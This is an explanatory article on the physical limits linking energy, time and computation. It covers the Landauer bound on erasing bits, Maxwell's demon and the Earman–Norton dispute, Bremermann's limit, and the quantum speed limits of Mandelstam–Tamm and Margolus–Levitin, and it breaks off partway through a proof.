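# Physical limits linking energy, time and computation

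## The quantities the limits are stated in

Physical limits on computation are bounds that the laws of physics place on every machine that processes information. Two of them concern energy. The Landauer bound, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued for in 1961, sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information. The Margolus–Levitin bound, from 1998, sets a maximum rate at which a system with a given amount of energy can pass through distinct states. Both bear on a question people now ask about AI systems, which is whether capping the energy a system draws would also physically limit how many operations it performs. The answer depends on what counts as an operation and on where the energy goes afterward.

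### Bits and logic operations

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Claude Shannon introduced the unit in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which measures information by a logarithm, and took the word "bit" from his colleague J. W. Tukey. As *What is Entropy* (Baez, 2024) explains, learning that an event of probability p has happened yields −log₂ p bits. The rule uses a logarithm because the probabilities of independent events multiply, while information ought to add. Three fair coins can land in eight equally likely ways, so seeing the result yields log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A licence plate of seven random letters or digits yields about 36 bits.

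When the alternatives are not equally likely, the average information is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th alternative. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, a coin that comes up heads a quarter of the time gives about 0.81 bits, and a coin that always comes up heads gives 0 bits. Engineers also use "bit" for the place where a computer stores a 0 or a 1. A memory cell that holds a 1 nine times out of ten is one bit of storage, but reading it gives only about 0.47 bits of information on average. The Landauer bound in its usual form applies to a stored bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which holds one full bit of information.

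A logic operation turns input bits into output bits by a fixed rule, and a gate is hardware that carries out such an operation. NOT is the simplest operation whose output differs from its input.

| Input | NOT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

The input of a NOT gate can be deduced from its output. This is not true of AND, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, but it is true of controlled-NOT, which passes its first bit, a, through unchanged and flips its second bit, b, whenever a is 1.

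| a | b | a AND b | Controlled-NOT: new a, new b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |

Three rows of the AND column hold a 0, so a 0 does not reveal which row produced it. The four entries in the last column all differ, so each one identifies its row. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, the 1961 paper that the bound comes from, Landauer called a device logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely determine its inputs. AND is logically irreversible, and so is resetting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. NOT and controlled-NOT are reversible, and applying either of them twice restores the original bits.

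The formula for H gives the amount of information that AND loses. Two random input bits carry 2 bits of information. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, like the biased coin above, so it carries 0.81 bits. The difference of 1.19 bits is the average uncertainty about the inputs that remains for someone who sees only the output.

The controlled-NOT gate avoids losing information. Its second output is the exclusive-or of its inputs, a and b, which is 1 when the two differ. Exclusive-or on its own is irreversible, since a 0 could come from two 0s or two 1s. *Gates and Circuits* (1996), a paper on quantum logic, attributes the gate's reversibility to its keeping a alongside the result.

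However, a designer cannot simply replace every AND with gates of this sort. AND and NOT together can compute any function of bits. Landauer pointed out that a reversible machine restricted to functions of one or two bits has only four available (passing a bit through unchanged, NOT, exclusive-or and its negation), and that no combination of them yields AND. He believed that useful computers needed irreversible devices. Later work on reversible computing, which uses only steps whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs, showed that in principle they do not.

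People who measure AI computation usually count FLOPs rather than logic gates. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation, with a sign, significant digits and an exponent. One FLOP takes many logic operations, and the number depends on the precision. The standard 32-bit format carries 24 significant binary digits. Multiplying two such strings by the schoolbook method takes one AND for every pair of digits, or 576 ANDs, before adding the results. The standard 16-bit format carries 11 significant digits and needs 121. Real multipliers use shortcuts, so converting a physical limit on bits into a limit on FLOPs requires specifying both the format and the circuit. Figures may be given in FLOPs, which measure an amount of computation, or in FLOPs per second, which measure speed.

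### Energy, power and temperature

The joule is the unit of energy, including work and heat. The watt is the unit of power, equal to one joule per second. According to *Kelvin*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, a 100-watt light bulb uses one joule in a hundredth of a second, while a 1-watt bulb takes a full second.

The natural unit of energy at the scale of a single bit is kT, Boltzmann's constant k multiplied by the absolute temperature T, in kelvins above absolute zero. Heat is disorderly motion, and kT is roughly the energy of that motion in each moving part. In air at room temperature, molecules move in every direction at an average of about 500 metres per second, though by NIST's figures some travel at 223 and others at 717. The same NIST page relates energy to temperature by E = kT, which is only approximate. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary entry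 *Boltzmann constant* (2020) gives the average kinetic energy of a particle in an ideal gas as 3/2 kT. The factor changes with the kind of motion, so kT is best read as a scale.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 1-watt bulb uses about 2.4 × 10²⁰ times that much energy every second.

Temperature scales with a system's thermal energy but not necessarily with its internal energy, as noted in the *SI Brochure* (2019), the reference text of BIPM, the international bureau that maintains the metric units. A charged battery and a flat one on the same shelf have the same kT, although the charged one stores more energy.

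In computing, kT is primarily the size of the thermal noise. Heat disturbs whatever part of a device represents the 0 or the 1 with an energy of about kT, so a signal needs at least that much energy to stand out. Landauer pointed out that this requirement does not prove that each operation must turn that energy into heat, and he used entropy to supply the missing step.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in, given what is fixed about it. BIPM writes it as S = k ln Ω, where Ω is the number of accessible states and ln is the natural logarithm. Baez describes it as the information one lacks about a system but could in principle learn. The formula is the same as the one for the licence plate number, apart from the constant k and the base of the logarithm. If the number of possible states doubles, entropy rises by k ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per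 kelvin, and the missing information rises by one bit. One joule per kelvin is about 10²³ bits.

By Baez's figures, each molecule of hydrogen gas under ordinary conditions has about 23 bits of entropy. The atoms in an aluminium licence plate have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ bits, compared with 36 bits for the number stamped on it. Baez disagrees with people who conclude from such disparities that information and entropy are unrelated, though he grants that a chemist dissolving the plate in acid can ignore the writing.

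Landauer's argument counts physical states, so it holds whether or not entropy is called information. He treated a bit as one feature of a physical object that may have many others. Each physical state of the object that reads as 0 has a closely similar counterpart that reads as 1. An object that is certainly in the 1 position therefore has half as many possible states as one that might be in either position, and its entropy is lower by k ln 2.

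Entropy is measured in joules per kelvin. When a body at temperature T takes in a small amount of heat dE, its entropy rises by dE/T. Raising the entropy of a room by k ln 2 therefore takes kT ln 2 of heat, which equals the Landauer bound and is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

### Energy held and energy dissipated

In everyday speech a machine "uses" energy. The word covers two different things, and a swinging pendulum separates them.

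A one-kilogram pendulum bob on a one-metre string that rises 5 centimetres at each end of its swing has about half a joule more energy than it would hanging still. This energy changes from potential to kinetic and back as the bob swings, and each full swing takes about two seconds. In an hour, the bob falls through its 5 centimetres about 3,600 times, converting more than 1,700 joules in total from potential to kinetic energy. If friction and air resistance remove a thousandth of the bob's energy per swing, a clockwork that replaces the loss supplies less than one joule in that hour. The energy it must supply depends on the losses and hardly at all on how much the bob moves.

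Energy held is the average energy a system contains above its lowest possible energy. Energy dissipated is energy that has turned into heat during a process and is no longer available for work. In a conventional computer, almost all the electricity ends up as heat, so the electricity bill measures energy dissipated. The amounts of energy held and energy dissipated need not be similar.

Landauer described a case of the same kind inside a computing device. A particle sits in one of two valleys separated by a hill, where the left valley represents 0 and the right one represents 1. Changing a 0 to a 1 means pushing the particle up the hill, then braking it on the way down so that it arrives with no excess speed. The braking recovers the energy used in the push, so the operation requires energy, perhaps many times kT, but dissipates none of it. This works only if the particle is known to start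 on the left. A particle already on the right requires a different procedure, which is to leave it alone, but an ordinary computer applies the same procedure to its bits whatever their values.

The Landauer bound sets the minimum energy that must be dissipated as heat for each bit erased. The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast a system can change, based on the energy it contains. The more energy the system has, the faster it can reach a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from its initial one, and it need not lose any of that energy to do so. The constants in the two bounds reflect this difference. Multiplying Boltzmann's constant k by a temperature gives an energy, which can be used to express the minimum energy dissipated per erased bit. Planck's constant h is measured in joule-seconds, so dividing an energy by h gives a number of events per second.

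The speed of light, c, appears in these limits because mass is a form of energy, as given by E = mc². A kilogram of matter at rest has about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Estimates of the most that a piece of matter could compute include all of this energy, even though none of it is drawn from a power supply.

| Constant | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann's constant | k | 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin |
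| Planck's constant | h | 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds |
| Speed of light in a vacuum | c | 299,792,458 metres per second |
| Thermal energy at 300 kelvin | kT | about 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules |

The first three values come from NIST's *2022 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Constants of Physics and Chemistry* (2024). They are exact because the metric system now defines its units by fixing these values. The fourth is calculated by multiplication.

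### A cap on joules and a cap on watts

A rule that limits a computer's energy can take two forms. An energy cap limits the total joules the system may draw. A power cap limits the joules it may draw per second, which limits the total only if there is also a deadline.

A computer that dissipates, say, one picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) per FLOP can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in total under an energy cap of one kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules). Under a power cap of one kilowatt, it can perform 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second for as long as it lasts, which adds up to the same 3.6 × 10¹⁸ after an hour and about 3 × 10²² after a year.

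Both calculations divide the energy cap by the energy dissipated per operation, which they treat as fixed. This is reasonable for a given chip at a given speed, but it is an assumption, because some machines can in principle use less energy per operation by running more slowly. Suppose that halving the speed also halves the energy per operation. The same kilowatt-hour then powers twice as many operations, which take four times as long to complete. If slowing down kept saving energy at this rate indefinitely, the energy cap would limit how soon the operations could be completed, but not their total number.

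An energy cap therefore bounds the number of operations only if each operation requires some minimum energy, however slowly it is performed. The Landauer bound sets such a minimum for erasing random bits, but not for logically reversible operations.

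## 1949–1961: the minimum heat for erasing a bit

In a 1949 lecture at the University of Illinois, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated the least energy a computer must dissipate. A choice among N equally likely alternatives has an entropy of k ln N, and multiplying by the temperature T gives an energy of kT ln N. For two alternatives at 300 kelvin, he got about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. He took this to be the minimum "per elementary act of information", so that every decision between two alternatives and every transmission of a bit would dissipate at least that much. In *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982), the IBM physicist Charles Bennett cites the claim as typical of early thinking on the subject.

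Von Neumann also compared his minimum with real devices. He assumed that the brain dissipates 25 watts and that its 10¹⁰ neurons each fire about ten times a second, which comes to roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per firing. A vacuum tube that dissipates 6 watts and switches 100,000 times a second uses 6 × 10⁻⁵ joules per switch. Even the neuron used 10¹¹ times the minimum. He did not know why, though he suspected it had to do with reliability.

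The idea that every step must dissipate about kT was common in the 1950s, because a signal needs about that much energy to stand out from thermal noise. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled that people in casual blackboard discussions treated the energy associated with a step as energy that the step had to dissipate. The physicist Léon Brillouin reached a similar conclusion from a thought experiment, described by Bennett, in which photons detect the holes in a punched tape. Brillouin argued that a reading with error probability η dissipates about kT ln(1/η), or nearly 14 kT for one error in a million. Landauer cited Brillouin in 1961 rather than von Neumann, whose lectures were not published until 1966.

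### Which steps have to produce heat

Landauer's 1961 paper linked the minimum heat to logically irreversible steps. His main example was what he called "restore to one", which leaves a bit at 1 whatever it was before. For the particle in two valleys, this means that the same procedure must leave the particle in the right-hand valley, whichever valley it started in.

Landauer showed that without friction, no single sequence of forces can bring the particle to rest on the right from both the left valley and the right one. Frictionless motion also obeys the laws of mechanics when it runs backwards. If such a sequence existed, running it in reverse would therefore take a particle at rest on the right sometimes to the left valley and sometimes back to the right one. That is impossible, because the same starting point and the same forces can produce only one outcome.

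With friction, the task is easy. A strong push to the right, applied and released slowly, leaves the particle in the right-hand valley wherever it began. Friction removes the differences in motion that would otherwise show where it started.

Landauer thought that dissipation was useful in real computers for the same reason. He considered a circuit design of von Neumann's in which three oscillators vote on the state of a fourth. Each oscillator has one of two opposite phases. If all three agree, their combined signal is three times as strong as when one differs, because the odd one cancels one of the others. Without losses, a stronger combined signal would give the fourth oscillator a larger swing, although its logical value would be the same. Over several stages, these differences could build up and make a vote come out wrong. Losses bring every signal back to a standard size, which erases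 irrelevant details of its history.

This argument does not require a step to release heat if its input can be recovered from its output, as with NOT or controlled-NOT. In *Information is Physical* (1991), Landauer stated without qualification that a computer has no unavoidable energy consumption per step. In 1961 he had thought that useful computers needed irreversible steps, but Bennett disproved this in 1973 with his reversible machine.

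### The minimum from a one-particle gas

A box containing a single gas particle can serve as a memory. A partition divides it into equal halves, with the particle in the left half representing 0 and in the right half representing 1. The walls keep the particle at temperature T. Three steps reset the memory to 0 without anyone looking inside:

1. Remove the partition, so that the particle can roam the whole volume V.
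2. Slowly push a piston in from the right-hand end until it reaches the middle.
3. Put the partition back just in front of the piston and withdraw the piston.

The particle is now on the left, wherever it began. In the ideal case only the second step takes work, because the partition slides without friction and the piston withdraws through an empty half.

The work follows from the particle's collisions with the piston. In a box of length L, a particle of mass m moving along the box at speed v hits the piston v/2L times a second. Each bounce reverses the particle's momentum, delivering 2mv to the piston, so the average force is mv²/L. At temperature T, motion along one direction has an average kinetic energy of ½kT, so mv² averages kT and the force averages kT/L. Dividing by the piston's area gives the pressure, kT/V.

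The pressure rises as the volume shrinks, so the work is an integral over the volumes from V/2 to V:

W = ∫ (kT/V′) dV′ = kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2.

The particle ends at the same temperature as it started, so its average energy is unchanged. All the work has gone through the walls into the surroundings as heat.

The calculation also shows why erasing a bit faster takes more work. A particle that rebounds from an advancing piston leaves faster than it arrived. If the piston moves quickly, the particle strikes it again before losing this extra energy to the walls, so it pushes back harder and the work exceeds kT ln 2. The minimum applies in the limit of slow operation, and later research calculated how much work a time limit adds.

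### The minimum from entropy

Landauer's own derivation starts from the count of physical states given earlier and uses no gas or piston. Resetting a random bit halves the number of states it could be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2.

The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of a closed system does not decrease, apart from fluctuations. Landauer treated a computer with its own batteries as a closed system. If the entropy of the stored bit falls by k ln 2, the entropy of the rest of the system must rise by at least as much. If that rise comes from heat flowing into surroundings at temperature T, the heat is at least kT ln 2.

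This version covers any mechanism but, as Landauer pointed out, it does not guarantee that some machine can reach the minimum. The gas example shows that an idealised machine can come arbitrarily close.

The entropy version also applies to other operations: if the information in the bits falls from H₁ to H₂, the heat is at least kT ln 2 × (H₁ − H₂). An AND gate that keeps only its output loses 1.19 bits from two random inputs, so it must release at least 0.82 kT of heat, or about 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Landauer's worked example was a three-bit machine that replaces the first two bits with copies of the third, and the third with the AND of the first two bits' original values. This maps eight possible states to four and again loses 1.19 bits. His paper gives the minimum as 1.18 kT, which appears to be a mistake, because the loss in bits must be multiplied by ln 2, giving 0.82 kT.

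Landauer counted the states for both 0 and 1, even though a cell in a working computer holds only one of them at any given moment. He justified this by arguing that a long succession of resets on random data is statistically equivalent to a large collection of cells in thermal equilibrium, so the minimum holds on average over the succession. He also allowed that the heat might appear some time after the reset. A cell that was already at 1 may differ slightly, for a while, from one that has just been switched to 1, but these traces of the earlier state cannot accumulate indefinitely, and the heat appears when they disappear.

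### What the derivations assume

The step from entropy to heat assumes that all the entropy leaves as heat, into surroundings at one temperature. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, first published in 2003, points out that entropy can leave in other ways, for example by disordering the arrangement of something in the environment. A machine with a supply of blank memory could exchange each unwanted random bit for a blank one without producing heat. It would eventually run out of blanks, and erasing used memory to make more would produce the heat it had avoided.

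Both derivations also treat 0 and 1 as physically equivalent. If the 1 state stored extra energy, the memory would provide part of the work of resetting it, instead of the power supply, but that energy would have been supplied earlier, when the 1 was written. Landauer set aside the case in which the two states have different entropies, which he thought was more complicated but likely to lead to similar conclusions.

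The remaining assumption, that the bit is random, makes the largest difference in practice.

### Biased bits and known bits

The minimum heat for erasing a biased bit is lower than for an unbiased one, and is proportional to the information the bit holds. A cell that holds one value nine times out of ten contains 0.47 bits of information, so erasing it releases at least 0.47 × kT ln 2 of heat, or about 0.33 kT. Only a reset process matched to the bias can reach this minimum.

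Suppose the particle in the one-particle gas is on the left nine times out of ten. Before removing the partition, the operator lets it slide slowly to the right until the left compartment takes up nine tenths of the box. When the particle is on the left, it pushes the partition outwards and does kT ln 1.8 of work. When it is on the right, the operator has to compress it into a fifth of its former space, which takes kT ln 5 of work. The average gain is (0.9 ln 1.8 − 0.1 ln 5) kT, or about 0.37 kT. The operator then removes the partition and compresses the gas to half the volume as usual, which takes 0.69 kT. The net work is 0.33 kT, as the formula requires.

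An operator who skips the sliding step dissipates the full kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT, even when the particle is certainly on the left and needs no reset. If the operator carries out the standard procedure anyway, removing the partition lets the particle spread through the whole box without doing any work. The piston then has to push it back, which turns kT ln 2 of work into heat and leaves the memory in its original state.

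Bennett uses this contrast to separate logical from thermodynamic irreversibility. Erasing a random bit is logically irreversible, but it can be thermodynamically reversible, because the entropy merely moves from the memory to the surroundings. Running the process backwards recovers the work and leaves a random bit. Erasing a known bit with a procedure meant for random ones creates entropy, and the work cannot be recovered.

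Most data inside a computer are closer to the second case. The intermediate results of a calculation follow from its inputs, so someone who had the inputs could in principle work out every bit before erasing it. The circuit does not use this fact, so it dissipates at least as much heat as erasing random data requires. The simplest remedy applies to duplicates. If two cells are known to hold the same value, a controlled-NOT from one to the other sets the second to 0 whether that value is 0 or 1, and since the operation is reversible, it has no minimum heat. According to Bennett, seven identical tapes of random digits can be turned into six blank tapes and one random tape with no minimum heat, but the last tape cannot be cleared this way because no other copy remains.

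### The price at different temperatures

At 300 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ random bits. A one-terabyte drive full of random data holds 8 × 10¹² bits. Erasing them produces at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules of heat, the energy a 1-watt bulb uses in 23 billionths of a second.

The minimum heat is proportional to temperature, so cooling the computer lowers it. At 4 kelvin, close to the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit must produce at least 3.8 × 10⁻²³ joules, 75 times less than in a warm room. But a computer kept at 4 kelvin needs a refrigerator to carry the heat out.

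Suppose a refrigerator keeps the chip at temperature T₁ in a room at a higher temperature T₂. Erasing a bit releases at least kT₁ ln 2 of heat at the chip, and with it at least k ln 2 of entropy. The refrigerator cannot destroy that entropy, so it has to deliver at least k ln 2 to the room, which at temperature T₂ means at least kT₂ ln 2 of heat. The work that runs the refrigerator supplies the difference between the two amounts of heat. Even an ideal refrigerator needs (T₂ − T₁)/T₁ joules of work for each joule of heat it removes, which is 74 joules for a chip at 4 kelvin in a room at 300 kelvin.

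| Chip temperature | Heat at the chip | Work for an ideal refrigerator | Heat reaching a 300-kelvin room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kelvin | 2.87 | 0 | 2.87 |
| 77 kelvin (liquid nitrogen) | 0.74 | 2.13 | 2.87 |
| 4 kelvin | 0.04 | 2.83 | 2.87 |

The figures are minimums per random bit, in units of 10⁻²¹ joules. An ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as cooling the chip saves, and real refrigerators use considerably more. The energy limit for a whole installation therefore depends on the temperature of the place where the heat finally goes.

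A cold environment does reduce the minimum heat for erasing a bit. In deep space, at about 2.7 kelvin, the minimum is roughly a hundredth of its value on Earth. But cold objects lose heat slowly. A surface slightly above 3 kelvin radiates only millionths of a watt per square metre, so a computer cooled this way could erase many bits per joule but could run only at very low power.

### Maxwell's demon

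The bound also became the standard answer to an older puzzle. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that watches the molecules of a gas and operates a small door between two chambers. By letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, it would make one chamber hot and the other cold without doing any work. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, which would violate the second law, since that law forbids a machine working in a cycle from turning heat from a single source entirely into work.

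The physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule in 1929. *Exorcist XIV* (Earman and Norton, 1998) traces how earlier attempts to limit violations of the second law led to his proposal that the demon's memory and information gathering produce entropy. Szilard's engine is nearly the gas memory described above, run in reverse. The demon inserts a partition, looks to see which side the molecule is on, and records the answer. It slides a piston into the empty half, which takes no work, then removes the partition and lets the molecule push the piston slowly back. The molecule does kT ln 2 of work, drawing the energy as heat from the walls, and ends up roaming the whole box as it did at the start.

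Brillouin and others thought that looking at the molecule dissipated enough energy to offset the work gained, since the demon would need at least one photon to see it. Bennett argued in 1982 that the demon can look without dissipating energy, but has to erase its record of the measurement before the next cycle. Since the molecule was equally likely to be on either side, the record is a random bit, and erasing it turns at least kT ln 2 of work into heat, which uses up the whole gain.

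Counting entropy in units of k ln 2, and setting it to zero for a molecule confined to a known half of the box, gives these values when every step is ideal:

| After this step | Molecule and memory together | Change in the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with the memory blank | 1 | 0 |
| Partition inserted | 1 | 0 |
| Measurement recorded | 1 | 0 |
| Molecule has expanded | 2 | −1 |
| Memory erased | 1 | 0 |

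The total entropy never changes. The measurement adds none because it only makes the memory match the molecule's position, just as a controlled-NOT copies a bit onto a blank one. The expansion breaks this match, because the molecule could then be anywhere while the memory still holds a random bit recording where it used to be.

Bennett had to show that some physical device could measure in this way. He described a tiny magnet that normally points up or down. When a sideways magnetic field is applied, the magnet no longer favors either direction, and a slight disturbance from the molecule is enough to tip it. As the field slowly fades, the magnet settles into the direction that matches the molecule's position. Running the operation more slowly reduces the heat from friction, so the measurement can dissipate as little as one likes. This works only if the magnet begins in a standard state. If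 it already holds an old result, the new measurement overwrites that result and dissipates kT ln 2, but Bennett attributes this heat to the overwriting rather than to the measurement.

A demon with plenty of blank memory can therefore run for many cycles without erasing anything. With N blank bits, it can extract up to NkT ln 2 of work, which is why Bennett describes a tape full of zeros as a fuel. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, still present his account as the solution to the puzzle.

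### The dispute over what the principle proves

The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton rejected this use of the bound in *Exorcist XIV* (1999). They treated the gas and the demon as one physical system and posed a dilemma. If the combined system is an ordinary thermal system, the second law already applies to it and the demon must fail, whatever anyone believes about information. If it is not, something else must guarantee that the demon fails, and they found no independent justification for a principle about information that could do this. They called the two alternatives "sound" and "profound".

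Earman and Norton also pointed to demons with no memory to erase. The physicist Marian Smoluchowski considered a one-way valve with a light flap that fast molecules could push open from one side only. The flap would be at the same temperature as the gas, so its own jiggling would open it at random and let molecules back through. This explanation of the valve's failure does not involve information. Earman and Norton grant that the heat released by erasure can help people understand particular demons, but deny that it protects the second law.

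Bennett accepted much of this in his 2003 reply. He wrote that the two philosophers had made their point "with some justice", and he called the principle in a sense a restatement of the second law. But he defended its value as an explanation. Someone who first hears of the demon wants to know which part of the machine fails, and "it would violate the second law" does not answer that question. The principle also corrects the belief, which had misled von Neumann and Brillouin, that every act of information processing must dissipate about kT of energy.

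He conceded nothing on a second argument, in which Earman and Norton tried to design a demon that never erases. Its memory has two states, L and R, and starts in L. If the molecule is on the left, the demon follows one set of instructions and the memory stays in L. If the molecule is on the right, the demon follows another set, whose last step changes the memory from R to L. The memory is known to be in R at that point, so the change is reversible. Neither set of instructions includes an erasure, yet the memory always ends in L. If measurement also dissipates no heat, the demon can extract work without dissipating any, so Earman and Norton concluded that measurement must dissipate heat.

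Bennett argued that the missing heat is released when the demon returns to the start of its program. Both routines end by jumping to the same first instruction, after which the demon's state no longer shows which routine it has just finished. Bennett held that merging two possible histories into one state is as irreversible as resetting a bit, and so releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. The principle therefore also covers programs that discard information through their order of steps, without ever clearing a memory cell.

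The argument then turned to whether anyone had proved the principle. In 2005 Norton wrote that typical analyses assume the whole system behaves thermally, and then infer how much heat erasure must release. He also objected to treating cells that hold random data as if they were a gas in thermal equilibrium, as Landauer had done with his succession of resets. The philosopher James Ladyman and three co-authors offered a new proof in 2007, which Norton rejected as unsound. Ladyman and Katie Robertson defended it, and they review the exchange in *Going Round in Circles* (2014).

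The limit follows from the second law. If a device could reset random bits at temperature T using less than kT ln 2 of work each, it could be connected to Szilard's engine and clear the demon's memory with less work than the engine produced on each cycle. Together they would turn heat from a single source into work indefinitely, which the second law forbids. This proof does not meet the demand for a foundation independent of that law, but a limit on real computers does not need one, because chips are ordinary thermal systems. For such systems, Earman and Norton themselves derive an entropy increase from erasure.

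Two disagreements remain. One is whether any argument can establish the principle for all physical systems without presupposing the second law. The other is whether steps that erase nothing must create entropy. Norton has widened his criticism, arguing that thermal fluctuations force every step of a molecular-scale computer to create entropy, even a logically reversible one. Bennett holds that researchers have largely answered such objections with explicit models of slow, reversible machines.

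## 1962–1998: limits on the rate of operations

The Landauer bound sets a minimum on the heat a computer must produce but doesn't limit how fast it can run. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, proposed a speed limit in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). He conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. He was trying to make computers solve equations by imitating evolution, and he doubted that faster machines alone would make such searches practical.

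### Bremermann's conjecture

Bremermann counted a bit as processed when it passed through a channel inside the machine, such as the connection between the memory and the arithmetic unit. He added up the bits per second flowing through all these channels. The mass in his limit is that of a self-contained machine, including its power supply.

Bremermann supposed that a machine represents bits with energy levels. If a measurement can resolve energies only to within ΔE, a total energy E contains n = E/ΔE distinguishable portions. The machine can represent the most information by spreading these portions over many storage elements. With n = 8, a single element that can hold from zero to eight portions has nine levels, which represent log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Two elements that can each hold up to four portions represent about 4.6 bits. Eight elements that each hold one portion or none represent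 8 bits, so n portions can represent n bits.

Bremermann then used the energy–time uncertainty relation in the form ΔE Δt ≥ h. A measurement lasting Δt cannot resolve portions of energy smaller than h/Δt, so a machine with energy E can read at most EΔt/h bits in that time, or E/h bits per second. Since a machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy, the rate per kilogram is at most c²/h, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, which is called Bremermann's limit. His own figure, given per gram, is nearly 50% higher because he rounded up.

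Bremermann applied the conjecture to a computer the size of the Earth. With a mass of 6 × 10²⁷ grams and 10¹⁰ years to run, it could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, by an estimate he took from Marvin Minsky, and a grid of 100 by 100 black or white cells has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Bremermann concluded that speed alone would not overcome researchers' difficulties with pattern recognition and theorem proving.

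His colleague W. W. Bledsoe used this limit to derive a minimum memory access time. Fetching a bit takes time to read it and time to move it, and nothing moves faster than light, so a memory with a very short access time must be very small. Such a memory has little mass, so by Bremermann's limit it can deliver few bits in a short time. For a two-bit machine made of material no denser than 20 grams per cubic centimetre, Bledsoe found a minimum access time of about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. This limits the speed of a machine that takes one step at a time, but a larger machine can do many steps in parallel.

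### Where the argument is heuristic

Bremermann called his result a conjecture because, as he admitted, the argument did not cover every complication. Its weakest part is its reliance on a popular version of the energy-time uncertainty relation, in which the energy of a system multiplied by the duration of a measurement must be at least about h. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, a 1990 review by Bekenstein and Schiffer, distinguishes this version from an actual theorem about energy and time. The popular version can mislead. For example, it appears to rule out brief signals of very low average energy, although such signals are possible.

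Bremermann also checked his result against Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, which multiplies the bandwidth by log₂(1 + S/N), where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If the highest frequency is mc²/h and the signal is as strong as the noise, the formula again gives c²/h per kilogram. He later calculated the noise from the uncertainty relation and obtained about 3.8 E/h. Critics objected that Shannon's formula belongs to classical physics, and that Bremermann had not properly justified treating an uncertainty in energy as noise.

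The limit kept the same form despite these objections. Bekenstein and Schiffer counted the quantum states available to a signal of limited duration and energy, and found that a single channel can carry at most E/h bits per second. Physicists disagreed about whether any universal limit applied to many parallel channels, but Bekenstein and Schiffer showed that theirs holds for one natural arrangement of them. They left computation out of their review because they thought nobody yet understood well enough how the elementary steps of a computation relate to communication.

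### The Mandelstam–Tamm bound

A step of computation should leave the computer in a different physical state. In quantum mechanics, two different states can be so similar that a measurement may fail to tell them apart. States that a measurement can tell apart with certainty are called orthogonal. One way to define the duration of a step is therefore the time a system needs to go from one state to an orthogonal one.

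In 1945 the Soviet physicists Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm found a minimum for this time. An isolated quantum system need not have a definite energy. Measuring many identically prepared copies can give a range of values, with an average E and a standard deviation ΔE. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound is

t ≥ h/4ΔE.

Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, review the derivation. Let P be the probability that a measurement at time t would find the system still in its initial state. P starts at 1 and has to reach 0. The general uncertainty relation for pairs of measurable quantities limits how quickly P can change:

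|dP/dt| ≤ (2ΔE/ħ) √(P(1 − P)), where ħ = h/2π.

Substituting P = cos²θ simplifies this to |dθ/dt| ≤ ΔE/ħ. The angle θ must grow from 0 to π/2, which takes a time of at least πħ/(2ΔE), or h/(4ΔE). The bound gave the energy–time uncertainty relation a precise meaning, as a limit on how fast a system changes rather than on how quickly someone can measure its energy.

On its own, however, the Mandelstam–Tamm bound does not limit the speed of a system with a given average energy. Suppose a measurement of the system's energy would give E/p with a small probability p, and zero otherwise. The average is E for any p, but the spread, ΔE, is about E/√p. If p is one in a million, ΔE is about 1,000E and the minimum time is only about h/(4,000E). As p approaches zero, so does the minimum time.

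Such a system may not actually change that quickly. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (Margolus and Levitin, 1998) describes one that does not. It has four possible energies, 0, ε, nε and (n + 1)ε. The first two are equally probable, as are the last two. However large n is, the system first reaches an orthogonal state after a time h/2ε. If n is 20,000 and each of the two high energies has a probability of 1 in 80,000, the average energy is ε and the spread is 100ε. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound would then allow an orthogonal state after h/400ε, 200 times sooner than the system reaches one.

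### The Margolus–Levitin bound

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, both of Boston University, proved that average energy also limits the speed:

t ≥ h/4E.

Here E is the energy held. The proof takes five steps.

1. Write the initial state as a combination of states with definite energies, |ψ₀⟩ = Σ cₙ|Eₙ⟩. The probability of finding the energy Eₙ is |cₙ|², and these probabilities add up to 1. Set the lowest energy to zero, so that no Eₙ is negative. The average energy is E = Σ |cₙ|²Eₙ.

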